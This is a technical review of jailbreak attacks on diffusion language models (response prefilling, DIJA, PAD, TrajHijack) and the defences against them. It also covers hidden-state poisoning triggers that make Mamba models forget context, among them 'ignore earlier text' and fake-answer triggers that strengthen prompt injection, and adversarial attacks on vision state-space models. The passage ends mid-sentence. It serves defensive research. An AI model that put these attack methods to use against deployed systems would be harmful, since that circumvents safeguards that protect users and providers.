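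Three published attacks exploit the weakness by controlling part of the response: DIJA from Wen and colleagues, PAD from *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models*, and TrajHijack from Singh (2026), in *Re-Mask and Redirect*. A model that resists jailbreak prompts may have no protection against these attacks. Dream withstands most such prompts, yet TrajHijack succeeded against it on 81.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 76.1% for LLaDA-Instruct and 74.2% for LLaDA-1.5. LLaDA-1.5's further preference training made no clear difference. TrajHijack succeeded least often on requests about chemical and biological weapons (42.1%), which Singh attributes to heavier safety training on those topics.

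### Who can write into the response?

Users of an ordinary chat window usually can't place text in the response, but customers of an infilling service, which fills gaps in a draft, can. So can anyone who runs open weights on their own hardware. Li and colleagues class DIJA as partly white-box because it needs control over the initial token sequence.

TrajHijack needs more access, because the attacker has to change the response while the model is generating it. Singh argues that commercial services already provide this kind of access, citing Mercury 2, whose interface can stream a response's intermediate states. But a customer who can see those states can't necessarily change them, so the example doesn't show that TrajHijack would work on a commercial service.

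Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, so attacks on the response add little to what they can already do. They can also run the model without any protection that a provider adds around it, although refusals trained into the weights remain until someone trains them away. The weakness therefore matters most for hosted services that accept drafts with gaps.

It also matters somewhat for ordinary chat, because First-Step GCG exploits it through the prompt alone.

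### Training a refusal into the middle

To find which part of a response matters most for safety, Xie and colleagues fixed a phrase at the beginning of LLaDA-Instruct's responses to 100 AdvBench requests, or at the 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token. The attack worked better the later the phrase came. When a compliant phrase was fixed at the beginning, the model often started to comply but soon went back to refusing. When a phrase implying a procedure was fixed in the middle, the model sometimes began with a refusal, then abandoned it to fit the later text.

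The evidence on position is mixed, however. Li and colleagues found that a short compliant opening alone raised LLaDA-Instruct's ASR by 76.9 percentage points.

Xie and colleagues' defence, MOSA, trains the model to produce a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens. In each training step, the developer picks a refusal sentence $s^+$ and a harmful continuation $s^-$ and rewards the model by

$$R = \max_k \log p_k(s^+) - \max_k \log p_k(s^-)$$

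where $p_k(s)$ is the probability that sentence $s$ starts at position $k$ in that range. Each refusal sentence ends with an end-of-response marker, so even if an attacker controls the opening, the harmful part stays short. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original. Training on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes on two A100 graphics processors.

Xie and colleagues tested MOSA on LLaDA-Instruct against eight black-box attacks. On HarmBench, the attacks succeeded 64% to 80% of the time on the original model and 4% to 15% of the time after MOSA. When the same training targeted the first tokens instead, they succeeded 25% to 36% of the time, so the position of the refusal seems to matter for these attacks. MOSA was weakest against attacks that hide the harmful intent in a story or metaphor.

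They also ran some adaptive attacks. They retargeted three of the eight methods from the beginning of the response to the middle, and these succeeded 4% to 5% of the time. A version of GCG aimed at the 30th token succeeded less than 4% of the time. All of these attacks changed only the prompt, because the threat model gives the attacker no access to the response.

General ability fell slightly. Accuracy dropped from 69.8% to 68.3% on school mathematics and from 32.8% to 30.4% on programming tasks. These two benchmarks and the third, which tests general knowledge, do not measure over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Over-refusal is a particular concern because every training question was harmful, so the model saw no examples of questions it should answer.

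### Training from partly harmful responses

MOSA still starts every training example from a fully masked response. Yamabe and Sakuma changed the starting point. In their method, recovery alignment, the developer takes a harmful response $r$, masks most of it to create a partly harmful state $r_t$, and has the model finish from there. A separate reward model then scores the finished response $r_T$ for safety and usefulness, and training maximises the average score:

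$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(q, r_T)\right], \qquad r_T \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, r_t)$$

Training begins with few harmful tokens in place and gradually adds more, because with too many the model learned to write meaningless text that avoided a bad score.

The table shows the results for LLaDA-Instruct on JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as judge. The third column of figures comes from a control in which Yamabe and Sakuma used the same reward but always started from a blank response.

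| Attack | Original | MOSA | Same reward, blank start | Recovery alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Harmful tokens at step 1 | 17.3% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmful tokens at step 16 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| Harmful tokens at step 32 | 96.7% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |
| PAD | 67.3% | 32.3% | 40.7% | 1.0% |
| DIJA | 92.0% | 86.7% | 82.3% | 35.7% |
| First-Step GCG | 58.0% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 11.3% |
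| PAIR | 44.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7% | 77.7% | 75.7% | 72.3% |
| Crescendo | 81.3% | 66.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |

The last two columns are the best evidence for the proposed cause. Changing only the starting state reduced the ASR at step 16 from 76.7% to 8.3%. MOSA barely helped against DIJA or late interventions, which fits, since MOSA also starts from a blank response. However, Yamabe and Sakuma trained MOSA on different data than Xie and colleagues used, so the column doesn't test the original model.

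ReNeLLM still succeeded on 72.3% of requests, probably because learning to recover doesn't help a model that never recognises the nested request as harmful. Recovery alignment also worked less well on MMaDA, which had little safety training to begin with. DIJA's success rate there fell from 97.3% to 70.0%.

DIJA's measured success rate after recovery alignment depends on which model judges the responses. Llama Guard 3 classified 11.7% of LLaDA-Instruct's responses as harmful, while GPT-4o classified 35.7% as harmful.

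Yamabe and Sakuma tested a wide range of attacks but did not design a new one to bypass recovery alignment. The defence has one obvious limit, since half the attacks still worked at step 32, when the attacker supplied enough of the answer. Fewer harmful tokens were enough when responses were shorter.

Training took about 16 hours on four H100 processors, roughly 160 times as many processor-hours as MOSA, and on faster hardware. The average over eleven capability benchmarks rose only from 52.2% to 52.6%, and one programming score fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. An early version trained only on harmful examples refused too many harmless requests, so Yamabe and Sakuma added harmless examples. None of the eleven benchmarks measures whether this solved the problem.

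### Training the model to end the response

A2D, a method from Jeung and colleagues, teaches the model to stop generating a harmful response instead of writing a refusal. The developer takes a harmful response, masks a random share of its tokens, and trains the model to predict an end-of-response marker at every masked position. For safe responses, the model learns to predict the original tokens as usual. The share of masked tokens varies from almost none to all, so the model learns to stop at any stage of generation.

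The end marker works well as a refusal signal because models already use it to fill unused space. Jeung and colleagues also tried using a common word, a rare word and a symbol the model had never seen instead. These gave nearly as much protection, but the model scored between 55% and 61% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 63.2% with the end marker.

The models were trained on 30,000 examples and tested on HarmBench with five kinds of input. In the "fixed opening" attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the response.

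| Attack | LLaDA-Instruct | With A2D | Dream-Instruct | With A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 77.5% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5% | 16.7% | 41.5% | 9.4% |
| Fixed opening | 69.6% | 1.9% | 64.0% | 0.0% |
| DIJA | 82.9% | 1.3% | 84.4% | 0.0% |

Ordinary refusal training on harmful examples from the same dataset left DIJA's ASR at 79.6% on LLaDA-Instruct, so the improvement didn't come simply from more safety data. A2D also protected against DIJA under five rules for the order in which the model fills in tokens. In a harder test, the attacker supplied a harmful response with only one sentence missing. A2D reduced the ASR to nearly zero on all three models tested, while the other training methods left it above 60% on Dream.

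A2D appears to stop DIJA more completely than recovery alignment does, but the two evaluations used different requests, judges and response lengths. Published success rates for DIJA on undefended models also vary widely.

Jeung and colleagues tested over-refusal more thoroughly than the developers of MOSA or recovery alignment. The A2D models answered every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers then tested the models on the 70 longest such prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. After A2D training, LLaDA-Instruct answered six fewer of these prompts (47.1%, down from 55.7%), LLaDA-1.5 answered six more, and Dream answered one fewer. With so few prompts, these results rule out a large increase in over-refusal but not a modest one.

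The provider can also use the probability of the end marker to refuse early, stopping generation if it exceeds a threshold at the first masked position in the first step. With a threshold of 0.9, this made refusals six times faster on AdvBench and wrongly rejected 1.6% of XSTest prompts. General ability changed little. On LLaDA-Instruct, for instance, the mathematics average fell from 41.4% to 40.6% and the programming average rose from 32.6% to 35.0%.

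#### An attack that works better against A2D

In their harder tests, Jeung and colleagues still assumed that the attacker supplies harmful text and then lets the model continue as usual. TrajHijack interferes during generation, and Singh found that it succeeded 89.9% of the time on LLaDA-Instruct with A2D and 76.1% without A2D. Singh suggests that an ordinary refusal leaves words in the response that make it harder to push the model towards compliance later, while a model that has learned to stop silently leaves no such words.

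This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In Jeung and colleagues' own tests, attacks with a fixed opening succeeded only 1.9% of the time on the same model, so a compliant opening alone doesn't defeat A2D. The evaluations also used different judges. Testing both attacks on the same A2D model with the same judge would show how much an attack's success depends on interfering during generation.

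A2D still has the best published results for an infilling service that only accepts drafts. The TrajHijack result applies to attackers with deeper access, but it shows that A2D does not protect a model against all interference at every step.

### Defences added during generation

Some defences leave the weights unchanged and alter how the model generates text. DiffuGuard, by Li and colleagues, has two parts. The first adds randomness to the choice of which tokens to keep. At step $n$ of $N$, the model keeps the tokens with the highest values of

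$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i + \alpha_n R_i, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the model's confidence in token $i$ and $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The randomness is strongest at the start, when a refusal is easiest to lose, and fades to zero by the last step.

The other part checks for signs of an attack. It compares the average internal state $h_q$ that the model produces for the bare request with the state $h_p$ that it produces for the full input, including any supplied text:

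$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{h_q \cdot h_p}{\lVert h_q\rVert\,\lVert h_p\rVert}$$

If the divergence exceeds a threshold, DiffuGuard re-masks part of the first block of generated text and has the model fill those positions with different tokens.

Li and colleagues tested four models in six attack settings, including PAD, DIJA, AutoDAN and GCG prompts prepared in advance. DiffuGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%, or to 14.7% with a safety instruction added. The averages include GCG prompts that never worked on three of the four undefended models, so they understate the danger from the stronger attacks. With DiffuGuard alone, DIJA still succeeded 51.9% of the time on LLaDA-Instruct.

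Nearly all the protection against DIJA came from the check. Without it, DIJA's success rate on LLaDA-Instruct returned to 98.1%. Removing the randomness made no difference against DIJA, though the randomness did help against AutoDAN. DiffuGuard reduced LLaDA-Instruct's accuracy on school mathematics from 74.7% to 71.7% and hardly slowed generation. Li and colleagues found no significant increase in false alarms on a set of safe queries, but they didn't test any adaptive attacks.

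#### A retest with the opposite result

In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) retested DiffuGuard and found that it made Dream less safe. The table compares the two sets of results for DIJA.

| Test | LLaDA-Instruct | With DiffuGuard | Dream-Instruct | With DiffuGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, AdvBench | 98.7% | 51.9% | 99.2% | 6.9% |
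| Lee and colleagues, JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 76.5% | 35.8% | 56.7% |

On Dream, DiffuGuard also raised the attack success rate of a simple attack with a fixed adversarial prefix from 0% to 35.4%. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and may have used less suitable settings, but DiffuGuard's design could also explain the increase. Its check responds to unusual input, whether or not the model has complied. If the model has already refused, the repair can erase the refusal and then prevent the model from using the same words again. Counting how often the repair removes a refusal would test this explanation.

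Singh reports that another check attributed to DiffuGuard, which looks for tokens that turn back into masks, detected only 14% of TrajHijack attempts. This figure doesn't show how well Li and colleagues' divergence check would detect them, because that check works differently.

#### Steering the model's internal state

The defence that Lee and colleagues propose uses two directions in the model's internal representation. One separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other separates refusals from compliant answers. At each step, the position of the current state along the first direction determines a strength $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The defence then pushes the state $h_j$ of every masked position towards refusal:

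$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + g_t\,\alpha\,r\,v$$

where $v$ is the direction of refusal, $\alpha$ sets the maximum strength and $r$ adjusts for scale. After the first block, a small classifier estimates whether the response is unsafe. If so, the defence masks the whole block and 80% of the prompt, and the model regenerates both with steering.

The defence worked very well against the fixed prefix on LLaDA-Instruct, cutting the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 32.7% to 0.7%. It was much less effective against DIJA, whose success rate fell from 85.5% to 63.4%. On Dream, DIJA's success rate was almost the same with the defence (36.0%) as without it (35.8%). The success rate of a third attack, which rewrites requests to be more persuasive, fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on the two models. Lee and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to avoid the classifier or the steering.

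Over-refusal increased slightly on the LLaDA models, while Dream's refusal rate on XSTest fell from 33% to 24%. The defence needed 19.5% more computation and reduced LLaDA-Instruct's accuracy on school mathematics.

Masking the prompt is a crude remedy, because it may hide the user's request from the model. In a test of the DIJA attack on Dream, increasing the masked share of the prompt from 60% to 100% lowered the attack success rate from 77.9% to 26.5%. XSTest refusals rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that masking disrupts harmless requests less than harmful ones. But an irrelevant answer doesn't count as a refusal, so the refusal rate can understate the harm to legitimate users.

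Wang and colleagues' rule, which keeps a refusal word after it has been a strong candidate for several steps, gives a smaller improvement. On LLaDA-Instruct, it lowered DIJA's success rate on HarmBench from 40.5% to 34.0%. The rule can help only if a refusal word becomes a strong candidate.

### Detecting an attack from the model's predictions

Bach and colleagues try to detect attacks instead of changing the response. Their first signal is $R_0$, the ratio of refusal words to compliant words in the predictions for a blank response. They evaluate it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

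For plain harmful requests, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.90 across three models, though other tables in the paper give 0.94 for LLaDA-Instruct and 0.96 for Dream. The signal depends only on the starting state, so it works equally well when an attacker injects tokens at a later step.

PAD and DIJA add text to the starting state that shifts the model's predictions away from refusal before it has written a token, and the AUROC falls to between 0.15 and 0.49. The lowest value, for DIJA on Dream, means that in 85% of comparisons between an attack and a harmless prompt, the attack looked less like something to refuse.

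Bach and colleagues therefore add two signals that follow the model's predictions during generation. One measures how quickly the raw scores for all words move away from their initial values in the first half of the steps. The other follows the balance between refusal and compliance over the first quarter:

$$\Delta E(t) = \sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log \frac{P_{\text{refuse},i}(t)}{P_{\text{comply},i}(t)}$$

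In their picture of safe and harmful valleys, $\Delta E$ is positive on the safe side and negative on the harmful side. Crossing from one side to the other takes a minimum amount of movement in the predictions, which they call kinetic energy. If the balance falls from at least $\delta$ at step $t_1$ to at most $-\delta$ at step $t_2$, then

$$\text{kinetic energy} \;\ge\; \frac{4\delta^2}{(t_2-t_1)\,|M|_{\max}\,G_{\max}^2}$$

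where $|M|_{\max}$ is the largest number of masked positions in that period and $G_{\max}$ measures how strongly the balance responds to changes in the predictions. A larger safety margin thus forces an attack to cause more movement.

The two signals work on different models. On LLaDA-Instruct, movement in all the scores detected PAD with an AUROC of 0.90 and DIJA with 0.89. On Dream, that signal failed to detect PAD, with an AUROC of 0.52, but the refusal balance reached 0.98. Combining all three signals gave an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.96 for every attack in the main comparison.

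The bound doesn't establish Bach and colleagues' conclusion that an attack must either reveal itself at the start or cause detectable movement later. PAD and DIJA begin with $\Delta E$ already close to zero, so $\delta$ is small and the required movement is small too. $R_0$ misses both attacks, although Bach and colleagues argue that it would expose an attack that begins there. The good results for PAD and DIJA are therefore empirical and don't guarantee similar results for other attacks. Hard but harmless requests can also cause rapid movement.

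Bach and colleagues varied the strength of PAD and the timing of token injection and found no version that avoided detection and still produced harmful content. The weakest form of PAD escaped detection on LLaDA-Instruct but produced only fragments. These tests changed one setting at a time. An adaptive attacker would search for inputs that keep all three signals low, and the researchers leave that experiment to future work.

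The detector can't cause over-refusal directly, because a provider may send a flagged request to a stricter filter instead of refusing it. The detector needs no training and adds almost no computation. The provider chooses the false-alarm rate, but with a strict limit on false alarms the detector misses more attacks, especially PAD and DIJA on LLaDA and in responses longer than 128 tokens. The lists of refusal and compliant words have to match the language of the prompt. With English lists, $R_0$ became much less reliable on Chinese prompts.

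Bach and colleagues also tested DiffuGuard's divergence measure, which detected PAD and DIJA perfectly (AUROC 1.00) but did no better than chance on attacks that leave the starting response blank. The perfect score may mean only that the measure detects supplied text, because the harmless inputs were 450 ordinary prompts without drafts to complete. In an infilling service every customer supplies a draft, so a useful detector would have to distinguish harmful drafts from harmless ones.

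## Can an input erase what a state-space model remembers?

To some extent it can. In the main experiment, researchers inserted short texts into prompts for Mamba, a pure state-space model. Most of these texts lowered its accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points. Without them, Mamba answered 61.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The same texts had almost no effect on Jamba, a much larger hybrid with some attention layers. The evidence for irreversible memory loss, or that hybrids collapse, is weaker, and a scoring error may account for some of it.

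### How the state changes

A state-space layer updates its state once per token:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the layer's output. $\bar A_t$ is a decay factor on each number in the state, and $\bar B_t$ determines how much the current token adds. A decay factor of 0.9 leaves 12% of an earlier memory after 20 tokens, while a factor of 0.2 leaves 0.03% after only five.

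Older state-space models such as S4 use the same decay for every token. In Mamba, the decay depends on the input:

$$\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t))$$

The entries of $A$ are negative and fixed after training, but the layer computes the step size $\Delta_t$, a positive number, from the current token. For an entry of −1, a step size of 0.105 gives a decay factor of 0.9, and a step size of 1.61 gives 0.2. A small step size leaves the state almost unchanged, which lets the model skip a filler word, while a large one replaces old content with new. Whoever writes the input therefore has some control over what the model forgets.

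Long memories need decay factors very close to 1. For half of a memory to survive 1,500 tokens, the factor has to average about 0.9995. A single token with a factor of 0.2 then shrinks the memory as much as about 3,500 ordinary tokens would.

Attention stores a separate record of every token in its context, and later tokens don't change earlier records. An attacker may still draw attention away from a record but can't overwrite it.

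### The argument for erasure

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes hidden-state poisoning, an attack that exploits this recurrence. The attacker places a short text, the trigger, after the information the model needs to remember. Unlike data poisoning, the attack doesn't involve training data.

Suppose each token in the trigger multiplies the size of the old state by at most $\rho$, which is less than 1. After $L$ tokens, what remains of the old state $h$ has a size of at most $\rho^L \lVert h\rVert$. If the last token adds a contribution of size $m$, this contribution is larger than the remainder once

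$$L > \frac{\log(\lVert h\rVert / m)}{-\log \rho}$$

If the old state is ten times as large as the new contribution, two tokens are enough when $\rho$ is 0.2, but it takes 22 when $\rho$ is 0.9.

The bound also applies to ordinary text, because every token has a decay factor below 1. It therefore describes an attack only if some tokens cause much faster decay than usual. Later layers may also still be able to use a small remainder.

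Le Mercier and colleagues searched for six-token triggers that overwrite the state in Mamba's first layer. After the best trigger, the state pointed in almost the same direction as if the model had read only the trigger (a cosine similarity of 0.997). A stronger search optimised triggers for the same measure, but most of them damaged Mamba's answers less than plain sentences did. Overwriting the first layer's state is therefore not enough to make the model forget.

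### Measuring what the model forgets

Le Mercier and colleagues built a benchmark, RoBench-25, from the abstracts of 120 research papers published in 2025, each with two true-or-false questions. In the main test, the model reads one target abstract, then a trigger, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally answers the questions about the target. The seven standard triggers are sentences that any user could write. Some tell the model to disregard the earlier text, and others imitate an answer that the model has already given. The score is

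$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

so guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The table shows results for prompts that end with a reminder to use the target abstract.

| Model | Type | No trigger | Average over seven triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | state-space | 0.275 | 0.165 |
| Mamba-2-2.7B | state-space | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.058 | 0.086 |
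| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | hybrid | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | hybrid | 0.892 | 0.926 |

Without the reminder, Mamba's score fell from 0.242 to an average of 0.091. Le Mercier and colleagues report this as a 62% drop, but accuracy fell from 62% to about 55%. The effect is statistically clear for five of the seven triggers, but small in absolute terms because Mamba remembered little to begin with.

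The reminder also casts doubt on their description of the damage as irreversible. It raised Mamba's average score under attack from 0.091 to 0.165, more than twice the gain it brought without a trigger. Because the reminder comes after the trigger, it can't restore lost information, except for the paper's title, which it repeats. The model had therefore probably kept some of the information but failed to use it.

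#### Is the architecture responsible?

Neither Transformer in the table is an ideal control. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but its score was close to zero without a trigger, so a trigger could hardly lower it. SmolLM3 answered every question correctly, so the test could have missed a slight weakening. SmolLM3 is also instruction-trained, unlike Mamba, and Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no instruction-trained Mamba of similar size.

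Comparing triggers gives better evidence that Mamba wasn't simply obeying an instruction to forget. A fake answer stating that the earlier text had been deleted lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points. A nearly identical one stating that the text was safe and would be kept still lowered it by 5.4 points, while an irrelevant sentence about a lighthouse lowered it by only about one point. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the trigger looking like a finished answer. In ordinary documents, a new topic often follows a finished answer, so training may have taught Mamba to clear part of its state at that point.

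#### Mamba-2

Mamba-2 uses a single decay factor for each group of numbers in the state, so one small factor erases the entire group, but an attacker has to affect many groups at once. The seven standard triggers had mixed effects, and three raised the score. Le Mercier and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, propose triggers and refine them based on the results. Of the 95 triggers it tried, 37 reduced the score to zero.

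Mamba-2 answered about 56% of the 240 questions correctly without a trigger and about 46% under the strongest triggers. The score without a trigger is hard to distinguish from guessing. Since the model barely remembered the information to begin with, the benchmark can't show much about whether triggers erase it.

### A scoring error that looked like forgetting

Le Mercier and colleagues document a scoring error that can affect such experiments. A simple way to extract the model's answer is to remove as many characters from the start of the output as the prompt contained. One kind of trigger made the decoded prompt one character shorter, so this method cut the first letter off "True" or "False" and counted every answer as wrong. Under one of the seven standard triggers, Mamba's measured accuracy was 0%, when the correct figure was 59.7%.

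An automated search for strong triggers also exploited the fault. Of the 146 triggers it tried on Mamba, 38 scored near zero for this reason alone. The benchmark's scoring formula makes the problem harder to notice because it counts any accuracy below 50% as zero, so a model that guesses gets the same score as one whose answers the program always misreads.

Another of the paper's findings appears to depend on the fault. Le Mercier and colleagues report a correlation of −0.97 between Mamba's benchmark score and the size of its 29th-layer activations just after the trigger. Recalculating the correlation from the corrected scores in the table's prompt format gives only about −0.1. The trigger with the largest activations, the one the fault had affected, didn't lower the score at all. Setting its score back to zero restores the −0.97, so the published figure probably predates the correction.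 The layer may still matter, because a search for triggers that maximise its activations found one that lowered the score to 0.117.

### Do attention layers remove the weakness?

In a hybrid model, attention layers can remove this vulnerability for any information they can still access. They record each token as the model reads it, so a trigger that comes later can't change the records of the target abstract. The attacker would have to stop the model from using those records. Whether the model relies on them depends on its training and on how far back its attention layers reach.

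The results for Jamba fit this explanation. It has 52 billion parameters and one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and none of the seven triggers reduced its score below 0.992. However, the test was easy for Jamba. The abstracts came to about 1,800 tokens, and a model with a nearly perfect score could have lost some of its memory without giving any wrong answers.

Le Mercier and colleagues write in their abstract that Jamba collapses under some triggers while pure Transformers do not. On RoBench-25, only one trigger made Jamba collapse, and it contains a special token that marks the end of a document. The same trigger also reduced the score of Pythia, a pure Transformer, to zero, though three instruction-trained Transformers resisted it. The scoring fault may be involved here too, because the faulty method dropped special tokens when decoding the prompt, which would shift the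 point where it cut the output. The paper's appendix identifies this token, used alone, as a case of the fault on Mamba. Until someone rechecks Jamba's collapse, it is poor evidence that the trigger erased anything.

Nemotron-3-Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, about twice Jamba's proportion of attention. Only one standard trigger clearly lowered its score, from 0.892 to 0.683. The same trigger raised the score of Mamba-2, whose layers Nemotron uses, so it probably didn't work by erasing the state. The trigger is an instruction to ignore everything above it, and Nemotron may simply have followed it, since it was trained to follow instructions.

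### The effect on prompt injection

Le Mercier and colleagues also tested whether triggers make prompt injection more effective. They hid a new task in the model's input, such as a message it was supposed to check for spam. The attack success value, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model carries out the hidden task.

| Text before the hidden task | Jamba | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
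| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Instruction to ignore earlier text | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Fake answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| Combination | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The combination raised the value by 0.253 on Jamba and 0.107 on the smaller Llama, but lowered it by 0.107 on the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that corrupting the hidden state makes Jamba more vulnerable.

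The results for the separate triggers only weakly support this conclusion. The larger Llama did better against the combination because the instruction to ignore earlier text also made it ignore the hidden task. A fake answer alone multiplied the attack's success by about 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama, which has no recurrent state to corrupt. Jamba also remembered the target abstract almost perfectly on RoBench-25 after similar triggers. It may have treated the original task as finished and moved on to the next instruction without forgetting anything. The risk to someone who uses Jamba to process untrusted documents is the same under either explanation.

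One possible defence is to screen documents before the model reads them. In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) ran 2,483 résumés through a separate Mamba model and trained a small classifier to recognise triggers from its activations. They compared each résumé with a clean version and with a version containing harmless text of similar form. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.3% for whole documents when it had seen the triggers in training, and 91.6% for triggers with an unfamiliar structure.

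These tests vary which triggers the detector has seen, but they don't include an attacker who optimises a trigger to evade it. CLASP also detects text that looks like an attack, even though that text may not cause memory loss. Its training triggers include a version of the trigger that had no significant effect on Mamba after the scoring was corrected.

### Do standard gradient attacks carry over?

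GCG should work on Mamba without changes, because Mamba is differentiable and generates text left to right. An attacker could also use GCG against the model's memory, by placing tokens between the abstract and the question and choosing them to make the correct answer less likely. Gradients may shrink as they pass back through many decay factors, but this matters less when the tokens are close to the question.

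Le Mercier and colleagues searched without gradients and mostly optimised internal measures rather than the model's answer, so their results are, as they acknowledge, a lower bound on what an attacker with full access could achieve. Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, used gradients to shrink Mamba's decay factors and reports that accuracy fell from 72.3% to 19.8%. However, 72.3% is implausibly high for the 130-million-parameter model used in the main tests.

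#### PGD on images

PGD also works unchanged on VMamba, an image classifier that reads image patches in sequence along four paths. Two studies from 2024 compared early versions of VMamba with Swin, a Transformer for images, using models trained without adversarial training. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) found VMamba considerably more robust, but used only five steps of PGD and allowed changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value.

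In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) ran 20-step attacks that could change pixel values by up to 8/255. Accuracy fell almost to zero for nearly every model, including VMamba and MambaVision, a hybrid with attention. Under a single-step attack of the same size, the smallest VMamba had higher accuracy than the smallest Swin (42.9% versus 28.9%), but the largest VMamba had lower accuracy than the largest Swin (51.2% versus 54.8%). Attacks transferred poorly between the two families. The smallest Swin kept 72.2% accuracy on images altered to fool the smallest VMamba, so a transfer attack alone would have made either model look robust.

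#### Which parts of VMamba are weak?

To find out which parts of VMamba the attack exploits, Du and colleagues blocked the gradient through one component at a time. Blocking the gradient of $B$, which controls what enters the state, made PGD less effective on every model. The small VMamba's accuracy under PGD rose from 34.5% to 45.6%. Blocking $C$, which controls what the layer reads out, had a clear effect only on the larger models. Much of the gradient information that helps the attack therefore passes through $B$ and $C$.

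Blocking the gradient of $A$ changed nothing. Du and colleagues suggest this is because PGD has trouble estimating that gradient. A simpler explanation is that $A$ is a fixed weight. PGD uses the gradient with respect to the image, and the image does not affect $A$, so blocking the gradient of $A$ leaves the image gradient unchanged. By contrast, VMamba computes $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ from the image.

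The results for the step size $\Delta$ are the most informative. The table gives accuracy under PGD with the 1/255 limit.

| Size | VMamba, full gradient | VMamba, gradient of Δ blocked | Swin, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 28.3% | 31.9% | 7.3% |
| Small | 34.5% | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Base | 33.8% | 23.2% | 21.6% |

On the two larger models, the attack became stronger when it ignored the part of the true gradient that passes through $\Delta$. Du and colleagues conclude that $\Delta$ protects the model, but each model was the same in both tests and only the attacker's gradient changed. The attack's improvement is a sign of obfuscated gradients, and blocking the gradient through $\Delta$ works like the substitute gradients attackers use to get around them.

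Judging each VMamba model by the stronger attack reduces the Base model's lead over Swin from 12.2 points to 1.6. The Tiny model still leads by 21 points, though only against this weak attack. Alternative gradients might have lowered Swin's accuracy too, but Du and colleagues didn't try them on it.

### Adversarial training

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, tested whether adversarial training works on these architectures. They trained small four-layer models to classify CIFAR-10 images, read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. The models included S4, DSS and S5, which are older state-space designs with fixed decay factors, and Mega, which adds attention to a simple state-space layer. One training method used images altered by PGD. The other, TRADES, also penalises differences between the model's predictions for the clean and altered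 versions of an image.

| Model | Clean, PGD training | Under PGD, PGD training | Under AutoAttack, PGD training | Under AutoAttack, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.7% | 36.2% | 30.9% | 30.6% |
| DSS | 64.9% | 37.3% | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| S5 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 28.9% | 26.6% |
| Mamba | 58.7% | 36.0% | 33.1% | 29.9% |
| Mega | 72.5% | 40.5% | 25.8% | 37.5% |

Adversarial training helps, since all five models had less than 1% accuracy under AutoAttack after ordinary training. Qi and colleagues conclude that attention gives the best balance between clean accuracy and robustness. This is true of the models trained with TRADES, but after PGD training, Mega was the most accurate under PGD and the least accurate under AutoAttack, where Mamba did best. Mega also overfitted during PGD training, and its accuracy under PGD fell to 30.7% by the end.

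On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, S4 trained with PGD adapted to that attack without becoming robust. It correctly classified 99.9% of digits altered by PGD but only 53.3% of clean digits, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.3%. Attention didn't help with TRADES training on MNIST either. Under AutoAttack, S4 had 89.0% accuracy, while Mega, which uses attention, had 11.1%.

Qi and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for Mamba's difficulties. They argue that when the step size approaches zero, the factor $\bar B_t$ can grow without limit and magnify the attacker's changes. But for a single entry $a$ of $A$ and the corresponding entry $b$ of $B$,

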